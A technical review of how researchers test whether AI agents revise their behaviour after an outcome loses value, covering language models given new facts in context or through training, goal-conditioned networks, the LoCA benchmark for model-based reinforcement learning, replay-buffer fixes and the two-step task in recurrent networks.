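Language models have had a lot of practice using the information in their context. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put false facts in a model's system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model generally used these facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless they were blatantly false. But it often abandoned them when asked to reason from first principles or when a second model argued against them. In *Can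 you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when an ordinary model goes along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always names the prompt as the source.

This makes success harder to interpret when the model learns of the change through its context. A model that changes course may have inferred that its action is now pointless, or it may be following what looks like an instruction. The wording can help distinguish the two. "The client has closed the account" is news about an outcome, and the model still has to infer that the client's report is no longer needed, whereas "Stop writing the report" tests only whether the model obeys. This applies whether the news is in the context from the start or arrives in a user's message partway through the task.

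### Goal and motivation inputs

A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal as a separate input from its observations. During training, the experimenter varies the goal and rewards the network for reaching the current one. At test, the experimenter freezes the weights and changes only the goal input.

Successor features allow a similar change. They extend the successor representation by predicting how much of each feature of the world the agent will collect, instead of how often it will visit each state. In the rat experiment with two actions, an agent might predict one pellet from pressing the lever and one drop of sucrose from pulling the chain. A separate reward vector gives the worth of each outcome, say 1 for a pellet and 0.8 for a drop of sucrose. Multiplying each predicted amount by its worth and adding the results gives 1 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain. If the experimenter sets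 the worth of a pellet to 0, the lever's total drops to 0 and the agent switches to the chain at once. This design almost guarantees that the agent will pass the test, so passing mainly confirms that its predictions are accurate.

The closest match to satiety is a network that receives its own level of need as an input. In *Neural networks with motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) multiplied the reward for each resource by the agent's current drive for it. In their simplest example, the drive for salt is −1 in normal conditions, so the agent finds salt unpleasant. After a diet without salt, the drive becomes +1 and salt is rewarding.

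In the main task, an agent moved around a grid of four rooms, each with a different resource. Entering a room gave a reward equal to the drive for its resource and reset that drive to zero. Drives for the other resources rose by one per step, up to a cap. An agent that stayed in one room averaged half a point per step, and one that alternated between two rooms averaged one point. If the cap was high enough, cycling through all four rooms with three steps in each earned 9, 0, and then 1 point per room, or about 3.3 points per step. The networks that received the drives as input learned the cycle when the cap was high and the two-room strategy when it was low.

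The researchers also trained 41 networks with the drive input held at zero. These networks could have followed the cycle using position alone, and doing so was the best strategy in three-quarters of the runs, but only one network learned to do it. This shows that the drive input helps a network learn. It isn't a devaluation test, because these networks never had a working drive input. To test devaluation, an experimenter would train a network with the input intact, then set the drive for one resource to zero before offering a choice.

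Homeostatic reinforcement learning builds satiety into the reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes the reward as how much the agent reduces the distance between its internal state and a set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10. At a level of 6, a meal worth 3 reduces the shortfall from 4 to 1 and earns a reward of 3. At a level of 10, the same meal overshoots by 3, and the reward is −3. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes that changes in internal state can lead an agent to avoid experiences it would otherwise find rewarding. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling* receive their own internal state as an input, and in one version their partner's as well, so a change in either can affect their choices without further training.

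An experimenter can be surer that a goal or drive input has reached the network than that the network has remembered something. But the network must also have learned what the input means. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) points out that conventional goal-conditioned learning has to include the goal in training and reward the agent for achieving it. If the drive for salt never varied in training, there is no reason to expect the network to respond sensibly when it changes. The rats, by contrast, sought sodium the first time they were deprived of salt.

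If a network has often received the input "not hungry" in training and earned more by leaving the lever alone, it may have learned that response directly, without using any link between the lever and food. A stronger test uses combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to visit three target cities out of ten by a short route, using a motivation input that specified the targets. It found the shortest route in 82 per cent of tests. But there are only 120 ways to choose three cities from ten, and training used 10,000 randomly chosen sets, so the network had probably trained on most of the test combinations unless the researchers kept them out.

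*Habits and goals in synergy* avoids goal inputs. Its agent learned to escape from a T-shaped maze by either exit while also learning to predict what it would see next. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the agent an image of a place to reach. The agent searched for internal settings whose predicted views matched the image, and acted on the best it found. It had never earned a reward for reaching that goal, so a stored response to the goal can't explain its behaviour. The method assumes that the agent's existing movements can reach the goal.

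If a network keeps choosing the same action after its goal input changes, it may have learned a habit, or the new input may lie outside the range it trained on. It may also have learned to ignore the input because the goal could always be predicted from the surroundings. For example, if food was the goal whenever the lever was present, the lever alone was enough to determine the right action. The experimenter can rule this out by showing that the same input changes other choices in the same surroundings.

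### What competence across many goals implies

An agent that handles many different goals well must have learned a good deal about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a precise version of this claim. They define a goal as a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth, n, as the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. If the agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, an observer can estimate P from its choices with an error of at most:

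√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent performs perfectly on goals of depth 51, the error in the estimate of P is at most 0.1. At depth 201 it is at most 0.05. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.5, the error at depth 51 is at most about 0.14.

In the proof, the agent gets a series of either-or goals. Suppose pressing a lever produces food 70 per cent of the time. The agent can take action A and then succeed if at most k of its next ten presses produce food, or take action B and succeed if more than k do. Its first action shows which result it treats as more likely. A perfect agent picks "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more, so the value of k at which it switches indicates that the probability is near 0.7.

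The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent must see the full state and have a deterministic policy. Cifuentes extends the result to random policies and partly hidden states when the failure rate is below one half. The goals must still refer to the hidden states, because an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the hidden states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement on average performance. Richens and colleagues' experiment also suggests that doing well on every goal matters less in practice. They trained agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, but the researchers still recovered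 models with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem does not imply that every capable agent will pass a devaluation test. It already assumes that the agent does well when the change comes through the goal input and the new goal is one of those covered. It does not apply to an agent trained for a single goal, which is the usual subject of a devaluation experiment. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

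Even for a general agent, the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model also describes the environment in which the agent is competent. If the lever stops producing food while the weights are frozen, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will adapt. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent fails its goals in the real environment, one can construct a false model in which it looks competent. An experimenter therefore has to measure the agent's success before trusting a model recovered from its choices.

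The method also requires the observer to know the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both a goal and a model from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. An agent that keeps pressing after a devaluation might value pressing for its own sake, or have a false model in which the lever produces something else it values.

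### Weight updates

The remaining option is to train the network on the news. The new training data may be experiences of the devalued outcome or, for a language model, text about it. To keep the logic of the rat experiment, the data must leave out the original action, just as the rat had to fall ill away from the lever. The experimenter then freezes the weights again and offers the old choice with no reminder. (An agent that relearns from a store of past experience may also keep training on the outcome's old value.)

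A network can learn information in this way and still not use it, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in several experiments on latent learning. Latent learning is the ability to learn something that has no immediate use and apply it later, as rats did when they explored a maze before it contained food. One experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into symbols drawn from a set of 128. In training, the network saw every codebook's full definition, along with 64 examples of encoding without the definition and 64 with it. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of all the encoding examples, so the network saw them only in the definitions.

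After training, the network could recite the definitions, including those symbols, and could encode the symbols when the definition was in its context. Its accuracy was close to zero when it had to encode them from its weights alone. In a second experiment, a network was trained on 20,000 relations between invented entities and on the reverse of all but 200 of them. It could recall those 200 in the direction it had learned and could reverse relations that were in its context, but it almost never produced the missing reversals from its weights alone.

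The maze experiment comes closest to a devaluation test. Each maze held 20 objects, of which 15 served as goals in training and 5 never did, although the agent often passed them. One group of agents learned by reinforcement in 3,072 mazes, and another by imitating optimal routes in 100 smaller ones. Both groups were much worse at finding the 5 objects that had never been goals than the other 15, and some of their successes may have come from wandering. Inattention during training is unlikely to explain the reinforcement learners' results, because they also had to reconstruct everything they saw.

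Lampinen and colleagues then put relevant training episodes back into the network's context. This largely solved the codebook and reversal tasks and significantly improved navigation, though performance there was still far from perfect. Irrelevant episodes did not help with the reversals. The networks had therefore kept the information, but could reason with it only when it was in their context. An agent might fail a devaluation test in the same way, if its weights store the fact that an outcome has lost its value but this does not affect its choice.

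Pretrained language models have similar trouble. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on unfamiliar biomedical and academic facts. A model might learn separately that a gene is expressed in the embryo and that a drug targets that gene, then be asked which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. The models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that combined two of them.

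To find out why, Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer of the network to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the joined questions rose to between 18 and 54 per cent. The copying added no new information, so many of the failures seem to have come from facts stored in layers where the model couldn't use them for its reasoning. Choosing the best layers required knowing the right answers, so these figures are an upper limit on what the copying can achieve.

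Whether a model can apply a fact it has learned depends heavily on the form of the training data. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They then asked questions that required applying the fact, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into liquid. When training only repeated a statement of the fact, the share of answers that showed knowledge of it exceeded the share that were correct by 26 to 28 percentage points. With 24 varied examples, the gap fell to 3 or 4 points. It was 5.4 points when those examples included no applications, so the models hadn't merely memorized the answers.

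Later training can also undo the update. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in sequence and then tested it on the first nineteen. It answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46 per cent after training on varied examples. For some facts, the model failed every question but still gave the fact's wording a higher probability than before training. An experimenter who devalues several outcomes in turn should therefore check that the model can still use what it learned about the earlier ones.

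Facts that a model learns in training can change its decisions in situations far from those the training describes. Slocum and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A model that had learned a false baking temperature used it in code for ovens and in answers to questions about bakery safety. The researchers also tested such facts in rough estimates, such as of a bakery's maintenance budget. The models usually held to the false facts when challenged, except when the facts contradicted basic knowledge.

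This is the best evidence here that a weight update can affect indirect decisions, but the same method could spoil a devaluation test. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, and the description included some of the fact's consequences. If documents about a worthless outcome also describe people giving up the action that produces it, they directly train the model to give up that action. The model might then stop without inferring anything from the outcome's value.

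Weight updates can also damage knowledge they weren't meant to change. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that changing one fact can turn correct answers about connected facts into wrong ones, even five links away. A model might therefore abandon an action because the update damaged what it knew about how to perform it. To control for this, an experimenter can train a second copy of the model on equally extensive news about an outcome that the action doesn't produce, similar to Adams and Dickinson's control group.

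If the model keeps making the same choice after a weight update meant to teach it that the outcome has lost its value, the experimenter can put that fact in the context of the original model, before any update. O'Neill and colleagues used this control and found that about 91 per cent of answers showed knowledge of the fact when it was in the prompt, compared with 4 per cent when it was not. If the model changes its choice when the fact is in context but not after the weight update, the update is the likely cause of the failure, and the persistence is poor evidence of a habit.

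## Changing a reward locally in deep reinforcement learning agents

Deep reinforcement learning agents choose actions with neural networks, and most learn about a change by training on new experience. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a devaluation test for such agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). It works like reward revaluation in the six-state example, but in a much larger environment. The experimenter changes the reward in one corner of the environment, retrains the agent only there, and checks whether its choices elsewhere have changed.

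### The LoCA setup

The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Reaching either one earns a reward and ends the episode. There are no other rewards. T1 lies inside a small zone that the agent can enter but can't leave, so an agent that starts there can only reach T1.

The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent starts from anywhere. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. Training continues until the agent has learned to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
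2. T1 now pays 1, and T2 still pays 2. The agent starts every attempt inside the zone, so it learns T1's new reward but never sees the rest of the environment.
3. The rewards stay at 1 and 2, and the agent can again start from anywhere.

The agent gets no signal that the phase has changed. To test the agent, the experimenter pauses all learning and observes where it goes. Like the extinction test in rats, the pause prevents new learning during the test from affecting the agent's behavior.

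Changing just one reward changes the best action almost everywhere because of how the agent discounts delayed rewards. In van Seijen and colleagues' first environment, a grid of 25 by 4 squares, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.97. From a square 12 steps from both ends, T1 is initially worth 4 × 0.97¹², or about 2.8, and T2 is worth about 1.4. After the change, T1 is worth only 0.7, so T2 is the better target.

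In the first phase, T1 is the better target unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2, because 0.97²³ is just under one half. After the change, T2 is better unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. In a grid only 25 squares long, the distances to the two targets differ by less than 23 steps from almost every square outside the zone, so the best direction reverses. If each step halved the reward instead, the nearer target would usually be better, and the change would matter only on squares about equally far from both.

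### From regret to pass or fail

Van Seijen and colleagues scored agents only in the third phase. They started each agent roughly midway between the targets and recorded how often it reached T2 within a time limit. The score, called the LoCA regret, adds up the shortfall over successive tests:

regret = sum over all tests of (1 − fraction of attempts that reach T2) × training steps between tests

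An agent tested every 1,000 steps, with fractions of 0, 0.5 and then 1, has a regret of 1,500. An agent that worked out the new best route during the second phase has a regret of 0.

In the grid, a planner that stored every transition and reward in a table had a regret of 0. Its regret stayed at 0 when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth, or made the environment five times larger by adding an irrelevant feature. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, had a regret of 14,920. Ordinary learning speed would not have distinguished Sarsa(λ) from the planner in the enlarged environment, because they had similar regrets when they learned the new task from scratch (30,090 and 32,980).

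Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, kept the two targets and their rewards but replaced the regret measure for three reasons. First, the score depended heavily on the time limit and on where the test attempts began. Second, in an environment with random movements, even a perfect agent would sometimes end up at the wrong target and incur regret. Finally, the agent can revisit the whole environment once the third phase begins, which lets almost any learning method adapt eventually. Good exploration or a good representation of the environment can speed this up without any planning, so the size of a regret above 0 is a poor measure of how well an agent uses its model.

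This version starts test attempts from anywhere and measures the average return, the total reward per attempt. An agent passes if its average return is close to the best possible in both the first and second phases, and fails if this is true only in the first. If the agent never learns the original task well, the result is inconclusive. The third phase becomes an optional check that the agent can learn the new task at all.

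Average return can mislead when it is used to rank agents that fail to adapt. Wan and colleagues ran three planners and Sarsa(λ), which has no model, in the grid, with a quarter of all moves going in a random direction. The planners did about equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. The other two then earned less than Sarsa(λ), because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept heading for T1 and collecting its reward of 1. Judged by return alone, Sarsa(λ) looked more adaptable than those two planners, although its behaviour had not changed. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by also recording which target each agent reaches.

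### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero, an agent that had achieved record results on Atari games by searching ahead in a learned model. They used Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 required the car to be almost still at the bottom. MuZero adapted faster than the model-free method Sarsa(λ), with a lowest regret of 2,240 compared with 7,300. However, it still needed more experience outside the zone, so it would fail a pass-or-fail test. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, could not solve the original task, so the researchers could not measure its regret.

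Wan and colleagues gave PlaNet an easier task and also tested DreamerV2. Both agents learn a model from images. PlaNet chooses actions by simulating many possible action sequences in its model, while DreamerV2 trains an actor and a critic on experience that its model generates. The agents controlled a two-jointed arm with targets in two opposite corners, and earned reward while the tip of the arm was on a target. Both learned to reach the better target in the first phase but did not adapt in the second.

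All three agents therefore learned and used a model, but did not change their behavior as a planner should. Wan and colleagues identified four reasons, which differ between agents.

### Four causes of failure

One planner that failed in the grid had an accurate model, but after each step it updated only the value of the state it was in. It stayed in the zone throughout the second phase, so the values of states outside it still reflected a reward of 4 at T1.

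Wan and colleagues believe that a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero searches only a few steps ahead and relies on a value network for everything beyond that. It trains this network partly on saved targets that it calculated when it visited each state. Replaying old experience from outside the zone therefore teaches the network the old values again. This is close to a habit based on cached values, although the agent also has a model.

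The other failed planner made predictions that assumed the old policy. It predicted where the agent would be two steps after taking an action, but the second step depends on what the agent usually does, and in training it usually moved towards T1. The planner's model would therefore tend to predict that a step towards T2 will be followed by a step back, which makes T2 look hard to reach. The successor representation has a similar weakness.

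Van Seijen and colleagues measured agents' regret after the reward changed. It was 1,680 for a model that predicted one step ahead, 24,870 for two steps and 34,770 for five. Yet when the agents learned the new task from scratch, the five-step model did best. A design that speeds up ordinary learning can thus make an agent much worse at responding to a change.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 store past experience in a replay buffer and train their models on random samples from it. After the reward changes, the buffer still holds many visits to T1 that earned a reward of 4. When Wan and colleagues left DreamerV2's buffer unchanged, its model overestimated T1's reward throughout the second and third phases. Even much longer training in the third phase did not stop the agent from going to the worse target.

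Wan and colleagues also emptied the buffer at the start of the second phase and refilled it with new experience. DreamerV2 then predicted T1's reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. Because states share the network's weights, training only on the zone can overwrite what the agent learned about other places. The agent now predicted a low reward at T1 but no longer predicted the higher reward at T2.

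These last two problems create a dilemma, because a buffer large enough to protect the agent's knowledge of T2 also preserves the old reward at T1, and a small buffer loses both. In 2018, *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* had already hinted at the problem with stale experience. After the rewards in a maze were reversed, two model-free agents adapted faster with a smaller buffer, while a model-based agent that kept separate statistics for rewards and transitions recovered quickly with either size.

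The dilemma also affects how to interpret an agent's persistence. In a later experiment with the same arm, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, as a model would if it averaged equal numbers of old 4s and new 1s. The reward at T2 was 2, so going to T1 was the right choice given this prediction. With the same simple averaging, T1 would look better until fewer than a third of the stored visits were old. A false prediction is therefore enough to explain DreamerV2's seemingly habitual behaviour here.

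### Repairs

Wan and colleagues first solved the problem without a neural network by modifying linear Dyna, which learns a model and uses it to update its values between real actions. The method's inputs divide the environment into small overlapping regions, so learning about one state barely affects predictions about distant ones. The original method failed because it planned from artificial inputs that matched no real state. The modified version planned from recently visited states and came close to the best possible return in the second phase, even when random actions replaced half of the agent's own. A version with neural networks still failed at every buffer size tried.

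Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues got neural networks to pass by changing which experiences the agent discards. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest experience when it is full. Theirs checks for stored experiences near the agent's current state and, if there are enough, discards the oldest of those. New visits to T1 in the second phase therefore replace old visits to T1, while experiences of T2 stay in the buffer. The agent judges which states are near each other using a separate network, trained early on to give similar codes to states that are one action apart.

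With this buffer, a neural version of Dyna adapted in both Mountain Car and a small grid. The buffer held about 30,000 experiences in Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, and about 25,600 in the grid, compared with 1.8 million. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted too. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a small ordinary buffer, it made the same prediction but forgot T2.

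In the grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers came close to the best possible return partway through the second phase and then got worse. For a while, their buffers held more new visits to T1 than old ones and still held some memories of T2, but later those memories disappeared too. An experimenter who tested only once could have classified the same agent as adaptive or not, depending on when they tested.

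Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model instead. Their agent groups states by reward, which in LoCA consistently produced three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each group has its own model and its own stored experience. When a classifier detects an unusual reward, the agent clears that group's stored experience and retrains only that group's model. The simplest version used three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Another version, with one shared network and a separate reward predictor for each group, used about as much as the ordinary agent. Both versions adapted faster than the agent with local forgetting.

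These repairs support the diagnosis for PlaNet and DreamerV2. Once the reward predictions were right, the agents could find T2 without a new way of planning. But Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that exploration was easy in these tasks and that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. The test also suits partial models unusually well, because the agent groups states by reward and the experimenter then changes the reward of one group. The results are weaker evidence that partial models would work where changes don't match these groups.

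### Changes in how the world works

A change in dynamics alters what an action does but may leave the rewards the same. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) studied such changes in DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. After the agent learned to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, Yang doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength.

Yang's agent detects the change from errors in its model's predictions. Each new error is compared with the recent average and measured in standard deviations. The agent then updates a running total:

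new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + standardized error − 0.5)

The agent adds to a running total when its errors are above average, and if the total exceeds 8, it discards all but its newest 10,000 experiences. For example, errors 2.5 standard deviations above average add 2 each, so the fifth such reading triggers the response. Slow changes during normal learning also shift the average, so they don't build up in the total. After gravity doubled in the simulation, the detector responded within 200 to 1,000 frames, and it gave no false alarms before the change.

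To compare responses fairly, Yang also ran tests in which the agent discarded its old experience exactly when the change happened. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after gravity doubled, this agent had an average return of 459, compared with 256 for one that kept everything. With weakened motors, the figures were 467 and 173. Replacing the dynamics model with a fresh one caused a sharp initial drop in performance but eventually worked about as well. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that discarded its experience levelled off at about 716, while the one that kept everything recovered to about 900.

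Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined when old experience is worth keeping. They start with a simple estimation problem. Suppose an agent has n₁ old measurements and n₂ new ones, each with noise variance σ², and the true value has shifted by M between them. The best weight to give the old data is:

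weight = (σ²/n₂) / (M² + σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂)

With 100 old and 100 new measurements, each with a variance of 1, the old data should get half the weight if the value hasn't changed, but only about 9 per cent if it has shifted by 0.3. Old data are therefore useful after a small change, but become mostly harmful as the change grows.

The experiments with DreamerV3 gave broadly similar results. The table shows the average return after each change for an agent that trained on its full history, one that used only its newest 10,000 experiences, and one that kept a more diverse sample of its past experiences.

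| Change to the walking robot | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently halved in strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored repeatedly | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old experience helped after large permanent changes, but it hurt performance when the old conditions returned or when nothing had changed. Keeping a diverse sample worked at least as well as keeping only the newest experiences in every case, so discarding by age isn't the only remedy. The benefit of discarding old experience also depended on the agent. In TD-MPC2, another recent agent with a learned model, using only recent experience raised the return by just 8 points after a motor failed on a different simulated robot, well within the margin of error.

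Discarding the oldest experiences would probably not solve LoCA. In the second phase, all the new experience comes from the zone, so an agent that kept only its newest experiences would lose its memories of T2. The equation suggests that the weight given to old data should depend on where they were collected. Old data from T1 should get almost no weight because the reward there has fallen from 4 to 1, but old data from T2 are as good as new data because nothing there has changed.

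### Whether anyone has tested transition revaluation

A transition revaluation test has to keep the agent away from the earlier states until it makes its test choice. Yang's experiments and those of Yang, Thompson and Konidaris did not do this. Their changes affected the robot everywhere, and the agents went on training under the new conditions, so the results measure how quickly an agent relearns.

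The same applies to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024), whose agents kept training throughout a changed grid. DreamerV2 adapted when a door that had opened with a yellow key began to require a blue one, but not when deadly lava became safe and opened a shortcut. An agent that has learned to avoid lava has little reason to step on it, so DreamerV2 may never have discovered the change. LoCA avoids this problem by placing the agent where the change happened.

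*Mars* (2024) measured how well a trained DreamerV3 agent performed in altered versions of Crafter, a survival game. The agent's average reward fell from 11.5 in the familiar world to 5.3 when the rules for terrain changed, and to 1.2 when three kinds of rule changed together. These scores don't show whether the agent failed to learn the new rules or failed to apply them in earlier states.

Alver and colleagues came closest to a transition revaluation test. In the second phase of one version of LoCA, they made the zone around T1 slippery, with a 20 per cent chance of slipping. The agent stayed inside the zone during this phase, so it did not visit the states outside it after the change, as the test requires. But T1's average reward also fell from 4 to 1, so an agent that learned the new reward and ignored the slipperiness would still head for T2 and pass.

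A clean test would keep every reward fixed and change only where the zone leads. For example, the zone could lead to a third terminal state that the agent has already learned is worth 1. None of these studies ran such a test, so their successes with local changes are evidence only about reward revaluation.

### Newer agents

These LoCA results date from 2020 to 2024. There seems to be no published LoCA result for TD-MPC2 and no separate one for DreamerV3, although both appear in the 2026 work on dynamics. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, October 2026), a review, still relies on the PlaNet and DreamerV2 results. It concludes that learning a model and planning with it do not by themselves show that an agent can revise what has changed while keeping what is still true.

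Some newer designs might do worse on LoCA because they are built to remember old tasks. The agent in *ARROW* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, has one buffer for recent experience and another that keeps a random sample of its whole past. The second buffer would protect the agent's knowledge of T2, but it would also preserve old visits to T1 that earned a reward of 4.

A correct model might not be enough for DreamerV3 to act well either. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all its experience. By the end, its average return on the second task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6, but its model distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task about as well as before.

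Nijjer then froze the model and retrained only the actor on imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill reliably in any of the three runs, but training the actor to copy its best imagined attempts restored it in all three. This shows that DreamerV3's actor can fail while its model remains accurate, although the experiment was not a devaluation test because no reward changed. If DreamerV3 kept heading for T1 in a LoCA test, the experimenter would need to check what reward its model predicted there. A prediction near 4 would suggest stale experience, while a prediction near 1, with T2 still correctly valued at 2, would suggest a problem with the actor or its training.

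## The two-step task in recurrent networks trained by reinforcement

The agents in the LoCA experiments learned about a changed reward by adjusting their weights. A recurrent network can also learn about rewards while its weights are frozen, through the activity it carries from one step to the next. Researchers have studied this kind of learning with the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the task for people in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). The rewards change slightly on every trial, so each participant goes through hundreds of small revaluations instead of one large devaluation.

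Each trial has two stages. In the first, the participant picks option A or option B. A leads to a pink state 70 per cent of the time (a common transition) and to a blue state 30 per cent of the time (a rare transition). B has the reverse probabilities. In the second stage, the participant picks one of two options specific to that state, each with its own chance of paying money. The chances for all four second-stage options drift between 25 and 75 per cent, but the transition probabilities never change.

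### A reward after a rare transition

Suppose a participant picks A, lands in the blue state by chance, and wins. Before this trial, A, B, and each second-stage option had a value of 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5.

The simplest model-free learner credits the reward directly to the first choice. It raises the value of A to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it tends to repeat A.

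A model-based learner credits the reward to the option it picked in the blue state, so the best option there is now worth 0.75. The best option in the pink state is still worth 0.5. The learner then works out where A and B lead:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

It therefore tends to switch to B, which leads to the blue state more often. If A had led to the pink state and the participant had won there, both learners would have favoured A.

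### Stay probabilities and the weight w

The usual analysis measures how often participants repeat their first-stage choice, depending on whether the previous trial had a common or rare transition and whether it paid. Model-free learning predicts more repetition after a reward, whatever the transition. Model-based learning predicts that a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward. An interaction score measures this reversal:

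score = (stay rate after common, rewarded − stay rate after rare, rewarded) − (stay rate after common, unrewarded − stay rate after rare, unrewarded)

In principle, the score is zero for the simple model-free learner and positive for the planner. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found a strong effect of reward and a significant interaction. Participants also tended to repeat their previous choice regardless of what had happened.

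Stay rates consider only the previous trial. To use the whole history of choices, researchers fit a model that mixes the two kinds of value:

net value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

A second formula turns net values into choices. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, give a version that includes a term for repetition:

probability of an option = exp[β × (net value + p × repeat)] ÷ the sum of the same expression over both options

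Here, "repeat" is 1 for the option chosen on the previous trial and 0 for the other. The number p sets how strongly the participant tends to repeat a choice whatever its result, and β sets how consistently they pick the option with the higher total.

The median w in Daw and colleagues' experiment was 0.39. In the example above, this weight gives net values of 0.68 for A and 0.57 for B, so the participant would still be more likely to choose A. B would be more valuable only if w were above about 0.71. If β is 5 and p is 0.1, the probability of repeating A is about 74 per cent after a rewarded rare transition and 81 per cent after a rewarded common one. For most people, then, the evidence of planning is a difference between two stay rates, and they may still repeat the choice more than half the time after a rare transition.

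### Learning in a network with frozen weights

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on a simplified two-step task with a model-free actor-critic method. Common transitions had a probability of 75 per cent, and the network made no choice in the second stage. In each episode of ten trials, one second-stage state gave a reward on 90 per cent of visits and the other on 10 per cent. The better state varied randomly between episodes, but the transition probabilities stayed the same. The network's inputs included the current state, its last action and the last reward. The researchers reset its internal activity at the start of each episode.

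This training creates a second learning process because no fixed preference works across episodes. A network that always picks A wins half the time on average, since A is the better choice in only half the episodes. A network that works out which state is more likely to give a reward can win up to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of trials. The training algorithm therefore favours weights that make the network retain information about recent rewards and use it in the next choice.

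After training, each outcome changes the network's activity, which influences its next choice, so the network can learn which state yields more reward in a new episode while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues call this deep meta-reinforcement learning because training the weights by reinforcement learning has produced a second reinforcement learning procedure that runs in the network's activity.

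With the weights frozen, the network's stay probabilities showed the pattern expected of a pure planner, although a model-free algorithm had trained the network. Without the reward input, performance fell to chance, which is good evidence that the network was learning from rewards within each episode.

Other experiments in the paper show how much the learned procedure can differ from the training algorithm. In one, the network chose among eleven arms of a slot machine. One arm paid at most 1, but the exact amount indicated which other arm paid 5. The rest paid 1. The trained network pulled the informative arm once, giving up some immediate reward, and then went straight to the best arm. In another experiment, reward probabilities changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. With its weights frozen, the network still behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in the fast episodes.

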